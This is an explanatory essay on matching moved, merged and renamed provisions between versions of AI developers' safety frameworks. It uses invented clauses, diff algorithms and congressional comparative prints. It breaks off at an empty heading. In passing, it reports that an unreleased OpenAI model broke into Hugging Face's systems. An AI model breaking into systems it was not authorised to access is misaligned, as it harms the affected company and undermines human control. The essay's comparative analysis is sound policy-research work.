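# Matching Moved, Merged and Renamed Provisions Between Versions of AI Safety Policies

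## Why reorganized safety policies are hard to compare

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge whether one of its most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do about that risk. Developers revise these policies, and some revisions change the order, headings and vocabulary as well as the rules. Anyone who wants to know what a developer kept, weakened or dropped must then match the passages, which means deciding which passage of the new version, if any, corresponds to each passage of the old one. The corresponding passage is the old passage's counterpart.

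### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. More developers published similar policies after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, a meeting of governments and AI companies. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers with such a framework.

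The names differ from company to company, but the parts are much the same. An invented clause shows them together:

> If a model can significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work and our safety officer has approved the release.

In the invented clause, biological weapons are the risk category. The capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a stop, is the ability to give significant help to a person with basic training. The tested safeguards are what the developer must have in place once a model crosses that threshold. The safety officer's approval is part of governance, the rules about who decides and who checks. The clause is a provision, which is any passage that sets a rule, threshold, category or procedure. It is also a commitment,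 because in it the developer binds itself to do or not do something.

Real frameworks spread these parts over many pages. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three categories that the company now tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI promises about a model that can find and exploit software flaws has to combine a category, a threshold, a safeguard rule and a review procedure from different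 places.

Safety frameworks now have some legal weight, although Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to keep a framework and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of a material modification, to publish the new text with a justification. Zhu points out that neither regime requires the developer to identify each commitment it changed. A regulator or auditor who wants that information must usually compare the texts.

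### The versions of the two policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their frameworks as living documents. Anthropic has published nine versions and OpenAI two. The table marks a revision as a reorganization if the developer changed the document's structure or basic categories, so that old and new sections no longer correspond. The last column gives the kind of account the developer published of its changes.

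| Version | Date | Reorganized? | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy** | | | |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Yes | Itemised changelog |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Itemised changelog |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No | Redline |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Yes | Narrative post |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No | Redline |
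| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No | Redline |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No | Redline |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No | Redline |
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework** | | | |
| Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version | – |
| 2 | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Itemised changelog |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the clearest case of a reorganized policy, and Anthropic describes it in the changelog as "a comprehensive rewrite". Anthropic also reorganized the policy in version 2.0, which introduced capability thresholds and required safeguards as separate concepts and narrowed the meaning of its central term, "AI Safety Level". Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework introduced new categories and a new set of levels. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible than the old but expresses doubt that the text amounts to much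 of a commitment.

The other revisions are easier to follow, though some still make substantive changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a single footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the scope of one of its security standards. This changes what the company promises, but the passage is easy to find. In version 2.1, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, so one old provision corresponds to two new ones, while the rest of the document stayed largely in place.

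Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its public list of versions, on 2 December. OpenAI is revising its framework again. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and no version 3 appears to have followed by early December.

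In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements. It is a companion document, meaning one that a developer publishes alongside its framework. It is easy to mistake for a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation.

How old OpenAI's safety framework is depends on what one accepts as the same provision. Two press reports of the coming rewrite, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), date most of the framework to 2023. Yet by Zhu's coding, 32 of the 41 commitments in the 2023 Beta either changed materially before version 2 or did not survive in it. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly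 it binds, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows. The two descriptions may not conflict, since a commitment that OpenAI loosened in 2025 can still be a commitment from 2023.

### What developers publish about their changes

A developer can save its readers some of this work by publishing an account of what it changed. Zhu sorts seven developers' accounts of nineteen revisions into four kinds.

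A *redline* is a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion between two versions. Only Anthropic publishes them, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Six revisions came with an *itemised changelog*, which lists changes one by one. One of the six is OpenAI's version 2, whose appendix has twelve numbered items. Four revisions had a *narrative* account, which is continuous prose and usually the post that announces the new version. The remaining four, all by xAI, the developer of Grok, had no account of the changes.

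An itemised list of changes can look more complete than it is, because a single item often covers a whole class of provisions. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic reported making one set of safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". A reader can learn from this where to look and roughly how the rules changed, but not which requirements were removed. Microsoft's 2026 changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" without stating whether reviews became more or less frequent. The change was from reviewing the framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve.

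Narrative accounts are better at giving reasons than at listing changes. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 with a post about "some of the thinking behind the changes", and the changelog inside the document does little more than refer to that post. By Zhu's count, the full published account of the revision runs to about 14,000 words but lists only three discrete items, compared with 86 material changes.

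Across eight revisions that came with a developer's itemised or narrative account of the changes, Zhu judged that the account identified 140 of 392 material changes and their direction. It referred to another 134 without making clear what had happened, and omitted the remaining 118. The exact split is uncertain because language models did much of the coding under a single author, and the coders disagreed most over how specific an account must be to count as identifying a change. Even so, a reader who relied only on the developer's account would miss a large share of the changes.

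The redlines cover the revisions where readers need them least. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that 56 did not change materially. The redline for that revision marked all five material changes. Anthropic published no redline for the rewrite from 2.2 to 3.0.

Comparison is sometimes difficult because readers cannot be sure they have the right texts. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label, and judged most of the differences immaterial. But in one file, Meta had deleted words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Anthropic keeps a changelog of four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document, but has withdrawn the first three texts, so outsiders cannot check the entries against them.

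### A five-clause example

Suppose a small developer has a framework of five clauses and replaces it with a version that has four. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

| No. | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The safety officer will report to the board twice a year. | We will test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. |
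| 2 | We will test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. | We will keep model weights encrypted and limit who can open them. |
| 3 | We will keep model weights encrypted. | We will not release a model above the Critical Threshold until outside testers have confirmed its safeguards. |
| 4 | Only staff on an approved list may open model weights. | The safety officer will report to the board twice a year. |
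| 5 | We will not release a model above the Red Threshold until outside testers have confirmed its safeguards. | – |

The developer has moved the reporting clause from the top of the policy to the bottom, merged the two clauses about model weights, and renamed the Red Threshold the Critical Threshold without changing its definition. The testing clause has a new number but is otherwise unchanged.

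One move and one merge put every clause out of line, so comparing the versions position by position, old clause 1 with new clause 1 and so on, gives a mismatch in every row. The result is five deletions and four additions, which makes it look as if the developer had discarded its policy and written a new one.

Searching for the old wording works better. It finds the reporting and testing clauses word for word, and a search for "encrypted" leads to the merged clause. But a search for "Red Threshold" finds nothing, and a reader who stopped there would wrongly report the most alarming finding of the comparison, that the developer had dropped its rule against releasing dangerous models.

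Matching the provisions by content leaves one doubtful case. Under old clause 4, only staff on an approved list could open the weights. Under new clause 2, the developer will "limit who can open them", which leaves it free to choose how. This counts as no deletion if the old provision was a rule that access must be limited, since that rule survives in a weaker form, but as one deletion if the approved list was a provision in its own right. The number of deletions between the same two texts can therefore be five, one or none, and choosing between one and none is a matter of judgement that closer reading won't settle.

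Real frameworks are much harder to compare by eye. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains 69 commitments by Zhu's count and version 3.0 contains about 60, so there are more than four thousand possible pairs, even without counting splits and merges. A rule may also move from the binding part of the framework to a section of recommendations or a companion document, and a reader who compares only the binding parts will mistake the move for a deletion.

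Comparing the two versions therefore requires identifying which passages are counterparts and, separately, determining whether each counterpart still requires what the old passage required. In the example, the reporting clause only has to be found, since its wording is identical. The merged clause is clearly the counterpart of the old access clause, but it is an open question whether a promise to limit access preserves a promise to keep an approved list.

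Readers have to match provisions between the two versions before judging what changed, because matching errors lead to wrong conclusions about the changes. A reader who overlooks a provision's counterpart will record a deletion and an addition when the developer may only have moved a paragraph. A reader who pairs the wrong passages, such as the old access clause with the new testing clause, will report a substantive change that never happened.

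## What makes two provisions counterparts

A matching is a set of pairs, each made up of one old provision and one new provision that are counterparts. A drawing of it has the old version's provisions in a column on the left, the new version's in a column on the right, and a line, or link, between the two provisions in each pair. Mathematicians call this a bipartite graph because every link runs from one column to the other.

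In the five-clause example, the pairs are (1, 4), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 3), with the old clause first. New clause 2 appears twice because it merges two old clauses. A reader who regards the approved list as a separate rule will remove (4, 2). Old clause 4 then has no counterpart, and old clause 3 is no longer part of a merger, even though the reader still pairs it with new clause 2.

### Kinds of correspondence

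Counting the links at each end gives most of the possible cases.

| Case | Old : new | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in place | 1 : 1 | The rule on encrypting weights still stands between the same two rules. |
| Moved | 1 : 1 | The reporting rule goes from the top of the policy to the bottom. |
| Renamed | 1 : 1 | The Red Threshold becomes the Critical Threshold, with the same definition. |
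| Split | 1 : several | "We will test models and publish the results" becomes a testing rule and a publication rule. |
| Merged | several : 1 | A rule on encryption and a rule on access become one rule on protecting weights. |
| Many-to-many | several : several | "We will test every quarter" and "Tests will cover biology and cybersecurity" become a quarterly biology test and a quarterly cybersecurity test. |
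| No counterpart | 1 : 0 | The developer drops its promise to publish test results. |
| New | 0 : 1 | The developer adds a hotline for staff concerns. |

A provision that stayed put can have the same link counts as one that was moved or renamed, so the reader also has to compare place and label. A provision's neighbours are a better guide to its place than its number. In the five-clause example, the testing clause went from number 2 to number 1 only because the reporting clause was no longer above it. A provision can also be moved and renamed in the same revision.

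Other fields sort changes in similar ways, but not always in the same direction. *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing mathematical proofs, counts from old to new, as the table does. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) counts from new to old, so a merger is one-to-many. It covers 11,648 sentence edits in 314 revised scientific papers, of which only about 4% were splits, mergers or many-to-many changes. Most of those revisions were moderate, with about 18 edits for every hundred original sentences, so a reorganized policy probably has a larger share of such changes.

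How provisions match also depends on how much text counts as one provision. Ruan and colleagues point out that a new sentence is an addition to someone comparing sentences but a modification to someone comparing paragraphs. Anthropic's security requirements for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) are another example. A forum discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, sets the texts from versions 1.0 and 2.0 side by side. The version 1.0 text is mostly a list of security measures, while the version 2.0 text specifies the attackers that Anthropic must withstand and the criteria for showing that it can. If the whole standard is one provision, it has one counterpart with the same name, but if each measure is a provision, the links are many-to-many and some measures may have no counterpart.

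When an old provision has no link, the developer may have dropped it, or the reader may have missed its counterpart. Tsafrir and colleagues treat an unmatched passage as "unresolved" until a human reviewer decides that it is unique. *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) has no such category in its rules for comparing drafts, and marks every sentence as aligned, added or deleted. The category is worth having for safety policies because it keeps a reader who has only failed to find a promise from accusing the company of deleting it, which is a serious charge.

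Whether a relocated provision has a link depends on which documents supply the right-hand column, so Zhu records relocation as a separate outcome from removal.

### Four criteria for drawing a link

The simplest reason to link two provisions is that they share a label (a number, heading or defined term). Anyone can check this, and a developer that keeps a label usually expects readers to treat the provision as the same one.

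The same label can mean different things in two versions of a policy. Suppose a policy has Levels 1 to 3 and requires outside testing of Level 3 models. The developer then adds a new level at the bottom and renumbers the rest, but doesn't change the sentence requiring tests at Level 3. The requirement now covers the models that used to be Level 2 and no longer covers the most dangerous ones, which are now Level 4.

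In legislation, the same article number often refers to different provisions in different versions. Bui and Tran Minh (2026) compared the Vietnamese labour codes of 2012 and 2019 in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* and found 178 article numbers in both. For 155 of them, the two articles shared less than a quarter of their three-word sequences. Article 111, for example, covered workers' annual leave in the 2012 code and their weekly breaks in the 2019 code. When Bui and Tran Minh matched articles by similar wording instead, they found successors for 113 of the 2012 articles, and 92 of those successors had a different number.

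A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* seems to have mistaken two provisions for counterparts. He compared the version 1.0 definition of ASL-3, which concerned a model's ability to replicate itself, with a version 2.0 threshold for automating AI research, and concluded that Anthropic's thresholds had become vaguer. The two passages define different abilities, so comparing them can't support his conclusion, though it may be true.

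Old content can also get a new label, as with the Red Threshold in the five-clause example. Ruan and colleagues warn of a similar error with scientific papers, where someone who sees only two isolated sentences may mistake a renamed method for a new one. A reader of the whole document would see that the name changed throughout.

A guide to statistical classifications, hosted by the United Nations disaster-risk office UNDRR, gives definitions priority over codes and names. An entry in a list of occupations, for example, has all three. The guide calls a change of meaning a "real change" and a change of code or name alone a "virtual change". Ideally, codes and names would change only when meanings do, but the guide accepts that this is often not the case in practice.

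When a drafter has only renumbered provisions, a table of old and new numbers is enough to match them. Article 1134 of the French Civil Code, on the binding force of contracts, became article 1103 in 2016. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, uses a table of about 150 such pairs. The table is incomplete, partly because the reform also substantially rewrote some of the articles it renumbered.

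Shared wording is stronger evidence than a shared label because long passages rarely match by accident. A computer can also search for it. But shared wording misleads when it is boilerplate. For example, an old policy's section on biological weapons might end with "The safety officer will review these measures every year and report any concerns to the board." If the developer deletes that section and puts the same sentence at the end of a new section on cyberattacks, the wording matches, but the policy no longer requires an annual review of biological safeguards.

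Matching by wording also misses counterparts that the developer has rephrased. The old ASL-3 text called for honeypots, which are decoy systems that expose intruders. The new text replaces the term with "laying traps for potential attackers". A reader recognises the idea, but a search for "honeypots" in the new text finds nothing.

Provisions can be matched by subject matter even after they have been moved, renamed or reworded. This also suits the many readers who start with a question about a subject, such as what the policy now requires about cyberattacks. But a policy can treat one subject in many ways. "We will test every model for its ability to write malicious software" and "We will publish an annual essay on AI and malicious software" have the same subject, but nobody who relied on the test would accept the essay as a substitute.

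That leaves function, meaning what a provision does in the policy, such as triggering a test, blocking a release or making someone answerable. Function comes closest to what readers care about, and it can reveal a counterpart when everything else has changed. Suppose the old rule is "We will keep model weights on computers with no internet connection" and the new one is "We will limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold model weights." Both make theft harder, so linking them is reasonable if the old provision was a defence against theft. But the link can mislead a reader into reporting that the offline rule survives. The developer has replaced one protection with another, and someone still has to judge whether the new one works as well.

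Tsafrir and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that use different methods. At the confidence level they chose for display, their system linked the theorem and a shared definition across the proofs, but not the arguments. The system leaves a human reviewer to decide whether two passages share their reasoning or only play a similar role.

Whether two provisions share a function also depends on how abstractly one describes it. Almost every provision in a safety framework helps to prevent a catastrophe, so a description that broad would make almost all of them counterparts. Zhu's rule limits this by requiring the same category and the same object. The categories include triggers for evaluation, methods, disclosure and the consequences of a result, so a testing rule cannot match a publication rule merely because both concern malicious software.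 Renumbering a provision, rewording it or moving it to another section does not break the match. It seems right to use labels and wording to find candidates, and subject and function to choose between them.

### Existence, strength and merit

A reader who has found a counterpart still does not know whether it binds the developer as strongly as the earlier provision did, or whether the change was a good idea. Discussions of safety policies often fail to separate these questions from whether a counterpart exists.

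The forum discussion of ASL-3 security shows that people can agree that two provisions are counterparts while disagreeing about which is stronger. One participant complained that the new standard was vaguer than the old. Another replied that it was more specific about what mattered most, including which attackers Anthropic had to withstand. The first then changed their mind and decided that Anthropic should not commit to particular measures before anyone knew which would be most useful. Both had assumed that the new standard was the counterpart of the old one, and the change of mind was largely about whether a more flexible commitment was better.

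In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) more deliberately separate their description of the changes from their judgment of them. They find that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments and dropped its commitment to pause, but their view of the revision became more positive as they studied it. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. Someone can reject that argument and still accept their account of what changed.

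The texts alone rarely show whether a change is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer may revise a commitment because it has learned that the original was badly calibrated. Without a changelog or a stated reason, outsiders struggle to tell such adaptation from weakening. A developer can also change its published commitment without changing its internal practice.

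Deciding whether two provisions are counterparts while also judging whether the obligation survived can distort the match. A critic who dislikes a weaker provision may refuse to call it a counterpart, and so report a weakening as a deletion. A developer may present a loosely related provision as evidence that an old promise survives. This is another reason to settle the match first.

### Drift over several versions

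A reader may also want to follow a provision through several revisions. It is tempting to join the links together: if A matches B and B matches C, then surely C is the counterpart of A. This works if the matches are exact. It can fail if they are only close, as in these three invented versions of one clause:

- **Version 1:** "Before each release, outside testers will test the new model, and we will not release it without their approval."
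- **Version 2:** "Before each release, outside testers will review our test results for the new model, and we will consider their comments."
- **Version 3:** "Once a year, outside testers will review our test results for models already in use, and we will consider their comments."

Each clause has five elements. Suppose the rule is to link two clauses if at least three of the five are the same.

| Element | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
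|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Outside testers | Outside testers | Outside testers |
| Does what | Test the model | Review test results | Review test results |
| To which models | New | New | Already in use |
| When | Before release | Before release | Once a year |
| With what effect | Approval needed | Comments considered | Comments considered |

Versions 1 and 2 share three elements, and so do versions 2 and 3. But versions 1 and 3 share only one, the outside testers, so by the same rule they are not counterparts. Each revision changed two elements, so two such revisions can change as many as four, and a third could remove the one element still shared with version 1.

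A reader who follows the links from one version to the next can see when the outside-testing clause changed, and will report that it survived two revisions in a weaker form. Comparing the first version directly with the third is also useful, because it shows what is left of the original promise. Outside approval before release is gone, and there is now an annual review.

Designers of subject catalogues have faced the same problem. Under W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for linking concepts in different vocabularies, if A is an exact match for B and B is an exact match for C, then A is an exact match for C. The standard doesn't apply this rule to close matches, to avoid "compound errors" across several vocabularies.

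Williams and Freund describe a similar change to an exception in Anthropic's policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor threatening imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases in which another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adopts stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Each provision is recognisably related to the one before, but the emergency exception has become part of the normal rule.

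Direct comparison can also find a link that the step-by-step method misses. If a developer drops a clause in version 2 and restores it in version 3, the step-by-step record shows a deletion and then an addition, even though versions 1 and 3 both contain the clause. Zhu compared consecutive versions, so a reader could not add up those results to find how much of the 2023 policy remains in the current one.

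### Matching too broadly and too narrowly

A matching rule is too broad when it links provisions that have little in common. Real deletions then disappear from the results. If "We will consult experts where appropriate" can match any promise of outside involvement, a developer can drop an outside audit, a government test and a public review, and the results will show no deletions. Broad matching also hides additions, because a new safeguard may look like a continuation of an old one.

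A matching rule is too narrow if it rejects provisions that differ only in wording. A reworded provision then appears as one deletion and one addition, even if the new version is an improvement. For example, if "We will test models every six months" becomes "Our models will undergo testing every three months", a rule that requires identical wording makes it look as if the developer deleted its testing promise. The comparison also doesn't show that testing became more frequent, because the two provisions aren't paired.

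How narrow a rule should be depends partly on the documents. Kashefi and colleagues tell annotators that the difference between two aligned sentences should be a small part of the whole. This rule suits successive drafts of an essay, but it would produce many false deletions in a policy that the developer had rewritten throughout.

A disputed match in Zhu's data shows how hard it can be to decide whether two provisions are counterparts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" (a measure of the computing power behind a model that also allows for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Zhu first recorded this provision as removed in version 3.0. On re-examination, he accepted as its counterpart the new rule that Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three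 to six months, and changed the result to "weakened".

The first result does not show that Anthropic still has to assess risk at regular intervals. The second leaves the compute trigger out of the list of removals. Treating the two triggers as separate provisions would avoid both problems, because the six-month trigger has a plausible counterpart in the reporting schedule and the compute trigger has none.

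## Redlines and how they treat moved text

Redlines show insertions and deletions well but are much less useful for following a passage that has moved, because most comparison programs cannot represent moves.

### How a comparison program works

A comparison program treats each version as a sequence of units, which may be words, lines or paragraphs. It looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of units that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It shows those units as unchanged, strikes out everything else in the old version, and marks everything else in the new version as inserted.

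Suppose a policy has five paragraphs, A B C D E, and the developer moves D up to second place, which gives A D B C E. The longest common subsequence is A B C E, because those four paragraphs come in the same order in both versions. D can't be included because it comes after B and C in the old version and before them in the new one. The redline therefore shows A, *inserted D*, B, C, *deleted D*, E, so D appears as both an insertion and a deletion even though its text didn't change.

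The program can fill in a table to find the subsequence without trying every combination. In the table below, the rows are the old version and the columns are the new one. Each number is the length of the longest common subsequence of the old text down to that row and the new text up to that column.

| | A | D | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
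| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **E** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If a row and a column have the same letter, the program takes the number diagonally up and to the left and adds one. If the letters differ, it copies the larger of the number above and the number to the left. (Beyond the edge of the table, every number is zero.) The 4 in the last cell means that four of the five paragraphs can stay, so the redline needs one deletion and one insertion. The program works back from that cell to find which four. Many programs use faster methods, and some accept a list slightly shorter than the longest, but the units still have to keep their order.

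If the two versions are drawn as columns with links between matching passages, this means that no two links may cross. The link for D crosses the links for B and C, so the program must drop either D's link or both of the others. It drops D's because that removes one link instead of two. If D were ten pages long and B and C a line each, a program that counted words would keep D and show B and C as deleted and reinserted. A redline is therefore poor evidence of which passage the drafter moved.

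The redline also depends on whether the program compares whole clauses or individual words. In the five-clause example, only the testing clause and the reporting clause survive word for word, and they appear in reverse order in the new version. A program that compares whole clauses can keep just one of them, so it reports four deletions and three insertions. A program that compares words does better. It keeps the testing clause, shows the few words added to the encryption clause, and shows "Critical" replacing "Red". But it still strikes out the reporting clause at the top and inserts it at the bottom. It also strikes out all of the old access clause except the word "open", which it keeps only because the merged clause also contains that word.

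### Programs that detect moves

Paul Heckel's *A Technique for Isolating Differences Between Files* (1978) describes a way to detect moved text. The method first pairs identical lines that occur exactly once in each version, wherever they stand. It then works outwards from each pair, matching neighbouring lines that are also identical. In the example above, every letter occurs once in each version, so the method pairs all five and can report that D has moved. A line that occurs several times, such as a standard sentence about annual review, cannot serve as a starting point.

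Walter Tichy's *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (1984) instead describes a method that rebuilds the new version from blocks copied from the old one. Starting at the beginning of the new text, the method finds the longest run that occurs anywhere in the old text, copies it, and continues from where the run ends. Anything that doesn't occur in the old text counts as an addition. The method rebuilds A D B C E from four blocks: A, D, B C and E. Tichy proved that taking the longest run each time gives the fewest possible blocks.

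Common software now has similar features. Microsoft Word can mark moved text differently from deleted and inserted text, both when it tracks a writer's edits and when it compares two finished files. Tracking is easier because Word can record the move as it happens, while in a comparison it has to infer the move. Git, which programmers use to store versions of their code, can colour lines that disappear from one place and appear in another. By default it ignores moved blocks with fewer than twenty letters and digits, since short blocks often match by accident.

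All these methods look for identical text, so they begin to fail when the drafter also rewords the passage. Suppose the reporting clause moves to the end of the policy and changes as well:

- **Old:** "The safety officer will report to the board twice a year."
- **New:** "The board will hear from the safety officer every six months."

The two sentences state much the same duty, but the longest run of words they share is "the safety officer", which probably occurs throughout the policy. Heckel's method would find no matching line, and Tichy's would assemble the new sentence from short fragments that could have come from anywhere.

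Splits and mergers cause further trouble. If "We will test models and publish the results" becomes a testing rule in one section and a publication rule in another, a program that matches whole sentences finds neither. A program that matches shorter runs of words could find both, but a mark that joins one origin to one destination can't represent the split. In the merger of the encryption and access clauses, only the encryption clause survives as a run of six words, so the program would show the encryption rule as continuing and the access rule as deleted.

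Lowering the minimum length of a match helps the program find more reworded passages, but also causes it to report moves that never happened. Safety policies repeat phrases such as "before deployment" and "the relevant safeguards" so often that a short match is weak evidence of a move.

### Comparative prints in the US Congress

The US House of Representatives has required something like a redline since January 1929, when it adopted the Ramseyer rule, named after Christian Ramseyer of Iowa. Ramseyer complained that neither a bill nor the committee's report on it showed members what the bill would change in the existing statute. A committee that reports a bill to amend a statute must include a comparative print, according to *Comparative Prints; The Ramseyer Rule* in Deschler's Precedents, a collection of House rulings. The print shows omissions and insertions with struck-through type and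 italics, parallel columns or similar devices. If a member successfully objects that the print is missing or defective, the bill goes back to the committee.

The Senate's equivalent is the Cordon rule. The Congressional Research Service (2008) identifies the two rules as House Rule XIII, clause 3(e)(1), and Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 12. The Senate rule, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, also requires a print of "the omissions and insertions", but a Senate committee can dispense with it by stating that this is necessary to expedite business.

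Neither rule has a category for moved text. If a bill moves a paragraph from one section of a statute to another, a print in struck-through type and italics will show the move as an omission and an insertion. Parallel columns could place the paragraph beside its old text, but both rules let the committee choose the layout.

The Ramseyer rule also applies only to bills that expressly amend a statute. In 1963, Representative Frank Bow objected that a bill set a new closing date for a war memorial commission and the committee had not marked the change. Deschler's Precedents records that the Speaker overruled him because that section of the bill did not specifically amend the earlier law, so the committee did not have to mark it. If Bow was right about the section's effect, the bill changed the law without editing the text compared in the print.

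In 2017 the House added a rule that calls for two searchable public prints of bills about to reach the floor. One shows how the bill would change current law, and the other shows how its text differs from the version the committee reported. House staff and contractors built what is now the Comparative Print Suite to meet this rule. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), the software makes three comparisons: one version of a bill with another, current law with the law as a bill would change it, and a bill with and without a proposed amendment.

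To compare a bill with current law, the software retrieves the statute and applies the bill's instructions to strike or insert particular words, so it doesn't have to infer what the drafter changed. A developer that revises a safety policy usually just publishes a new text, so comparing two versions of a bill is the closer parallel.

Moves also cause the most difficulty in that comparison. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* report of April 2021 describes a bill on wilderness areas in Colorado that the House Rules Committee had combined with five others. Microsoft Word "over redlines" in this case, striking out the whole original bill and showing all six parts of the combined bill as new, although one of the six was largely the original. The Clerk's software detected that the bill had become part of a larger one.

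The software could also track some sections that drafters had both moved and edited. In the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, the Senate edited section 2005, on the Bureau of Indian Education, moved it near the end of the bill and renumbered it section 11005. The software found the section in its new place and marked the edits within it. It also traced five sections of a bill on economic partnership with Mexico after Congress turned that bill into a huge spending act.

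It had more trouble inside the wilderness bill. One version listed twelve areas in paragraphs 23 to 34. The next version dropped three of the paragraphs, moved two others to the end of the list, and renumbered the rest:

| Old paragraph | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 and 24 | Became 30 and 31, with new acreages and map dates |
| 25 to 29 | Became 23 to 27 |
| 30 | Deleted |
| 31 and 32 | Became 28 and 29 |
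| 33 and 34 | Deleted |

The paragraphs shared about three quarters of their wording and differed mostly in names, acreages and dates. The Office of the Clerk considered the software's output accurate, but a reader could not easily tell which three areas were missing. The project team hesitated to make the program match such paragraphs more readily, because that might produce too many false matches in other bills.

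These are the project's own examples, from a version it still labelled "alpha", and the Clerk gave no error rate. But they show that software can follow a moved and edited section if enough distinctive wording remains. All House staff can now use the tool that compares versions of a bill, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), and a Senate pilot began in 2025. The 2026 update mentions refinements to the language processing but nothing specific about moved paragraphs. Even an official-looking print may need checking. One *Comparative Print* published by the House Rules Committee Democrats carries a notice that it was generated by computer and is not an authoritative account of the changes.

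### Anthropic's redlines

Anthropic's five redlines do not cover the revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, which contains more material changes than any other Zhu traced. Zhu counts five redlines in seven revisions in his main text, but his table lists eight version pairs.

The revisions with redlines were smaller, though some affected important rules. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. In version 3.3, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

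Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish redlines. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish each new version by its effective date and to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". A prose summary could satisfy that promise, as it did for version 3.0.

In Zhu's trace of the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment and one of which added a commitment. Of the fifteen passages it marked, nine made up these changes and six were editorial, including the version number, the date and the new changelog entry.

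Anthropic's prose was less complete. Its website described two clarifications that Anthropic didn't think significantly changed the substance of the policy, and "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity". One clarification concerned the threshold for automated AI research, and the other confirmed that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. By Zhu's strict standard, someone who read only the website and the changelog would have missed two of the five material changes.

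One of the two changes concerned what Anthropic does with internal feedback on a draft Risk Report. In version 3.1, it "may also" use the feedback to improve the report. The changelog mentioned this subject but did not indicate whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. The other change concerned which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.1 includes models that could pose significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier report. Neither prose account mentioned a change to that comparison with earlier models. The redline showed the new wording in both cases, but Zhu found no statement from Anthropic of the direction of either change.

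The trace is good evidence that a redline can reveal changes that a developer's summary leaves out. But it covers only one revision, which left most commitments unchanged, so it provides little evidence about how well a redline would work for a reorganized policy.

### How much a redline discloses

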